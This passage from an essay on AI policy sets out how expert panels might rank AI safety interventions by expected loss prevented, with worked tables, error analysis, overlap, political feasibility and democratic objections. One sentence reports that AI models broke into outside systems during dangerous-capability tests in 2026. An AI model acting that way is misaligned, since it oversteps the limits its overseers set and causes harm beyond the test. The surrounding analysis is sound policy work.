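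| X prevents 3% of catastrophes | $360 million | $300 million | X |
| Y prevents 3% of catastrophes | $120 million | $90 million | X |
| X's risk would cost $1 trillion | $1.2 billion | $300 million | X |
| Both risks are 10 times less likely | $12 million | $30 million | Y |
| Both risks are 100 times less likely | $1.2 million | $3 million | Neither |

Y ranks ahead of X even at a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, the highest that Saeri and colleagues' experts gave any risk. But an error of a few percentage points in the estimate of X's effect is enough to reverse the order. A panel should therefore spend most of its time on the interventions' effects.

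Two risks with the same chance of "catastrophe" could differ a hundredfold in expected loss, because the top level on Saeri and colleagues' severity scale covers losses from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion.

If experts exaggerate both risks by the same factor, the ranking stays the same but the case for spending weakens. X stops paying for itself once they overstate the danger by a factor of 12, and Y once they overstate it by a factor of 30.

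All the estimates will be wrong to some extent. Suppose the errors in the two chances and the two effects are independent, and each has a 90% range, on a logarithmic scale, from three times too low to three times too high. X would then be the better buy about one time in four. Y is still the right choice for someone with only $10 million, but the case that Y beats X is much weaker than the ratios of 30 and 12 suggest.

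### What the sum leaves out

Interventions overlap. Suppose a third intervention, Z, would also prevent 10% of the catastrophes that Y addresses. If Y and Z stop different catastrophes, together they save $600 million, but if they stop the same ones, the second $10 million prevents no additional catastrophes. The simplest remedy is to pick the best intervention, ask the panel to re-estimate the rest assuming that one is in place, and repeat.

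Barnett and colleagues searched for good combinations by computer, because 31 options can form more than two billion sets. They measured harm reduction by having a language model rewrite stories about AI harms as if the policies were in force, then score how bad the new stories were. They trained the scoring on ratings from members of the public and acknowledge that it captures perceived rather than actual harm reduction. A panel could use the method to find combinations to discuss, but not to establish that they work.

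Side effects can cancel a small benefit. Y lowers the chance of a $100 billion loss by 0.3 percentage points, so it has no net benefit if it also creates a 0.3% chance of causing such a loss in another way. This is a concern for tests of dangerous abilities, because AI models broke into outside systems during such tests in 2026. The panel should ask about the chance of harm separately, preferably putting the question to people who would not run the programme.

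Political feasibility can also change the order. If Y is a law and the $10 million pays for drafting and advocacy, a 30% chance of passage cuts its expected saving to $90 million, below X's. The two are equal at 40%. But such judgements go out of date quickly, and American policy has already shifted since Romanosky and colleagues surveyed their experts. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that an executive order in June 2026 laid the basis for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the government still had not published its framework for AI models by October, so even the companies' obligations were hard to establish. The panel should report feasibility in a separate, dated column so that readers can update it without redoing the rest.

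Some harms have no accepted price, such as lost privacy or a rigged election. If the panel leaves them out, it treats them as worth nothing. Saeri and colleagues had this problem when experts had to rate the welfare of AI systems on a scale built around harm to people. They warn that the low ratings do not mean experts thought the issue unimportant. A panel can instead report deaths, money and damage to rights in separate columns. If one intervention does better on deaths and another on rights, the panel should leave the trade-off to whoever is responsible for the budget.

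### The case against ranking

One objection is that nobody knows enough to rank AI interventions. Morgan's paper distinguishes topics that experts know enough about to make informed predictions from those they don't, and AI catastrophe may belong to the second group. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he also warns against using experts' judgements as a cheap substitute for research. He is right that a panel can't create knowledge, and it should leave an item unranked if most panellists say they have no basis for an estimate. But a ministry with a June deadline will spend the money anyway. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* defends formal elicitation as one of the few options when policy can't wait for conclusive evidence.

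Another objection is that a funder facing this much uncertainty should fund several interventions, not just the one at the top of the list. Proper ranking leads to the same advice. Suppose each further $10 million spent on an intervention saves half as much as the last. Successive $10 million grants to Y would save $300 million, $150 million and $75 million, and grants to X would save $120 million and $60 million. The best use of $50 million is then three grants to Y and two to X, which saves $705 million, compared with about $580 million if everything goes to Y. The panel should therefore rank interventions by what the next $10 million spent on each would save, not by their value as a whole.

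Funders may want to spread their money more widely than this calculation suggests, because the estimates for one approach may all share the same mistake. They could keep some money for different kinds of work, including ideas that arrive after the panel has met. They would still need to rank the measures, because a funder with 27 measures and money for nine has to leave out 18.

The most serious objection is a democratic one, that experts have no special authority to decide how many dollars a life is worth or whether privacy matters more than growth. Barnett and colleagues found that the choice of weights strongly affected the result. Giving equal weight to cost, public preference and harm reduction produced a few cheap, popular measures, while putting harm reduction first produced a long and varied list. The people who bear the risk also don't usually sit on the panel. In Saeri and colleagues'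 study, experts rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable groups but gave them at most moderate responsibility for dealing with the risks.

Elected bodies should therefore set the weights and the budget, and be free to overrule the result. They need the panel's estimates to do this well, because a parliament that funds X and not Y has ranked them even if it never saw the estimates. If ministers depart from the tiers, they should publish their reasons beside the panel's, so that reviewers can tell a year later whether a bad outcome came from the panel's estimates or from the decision to set them aside.
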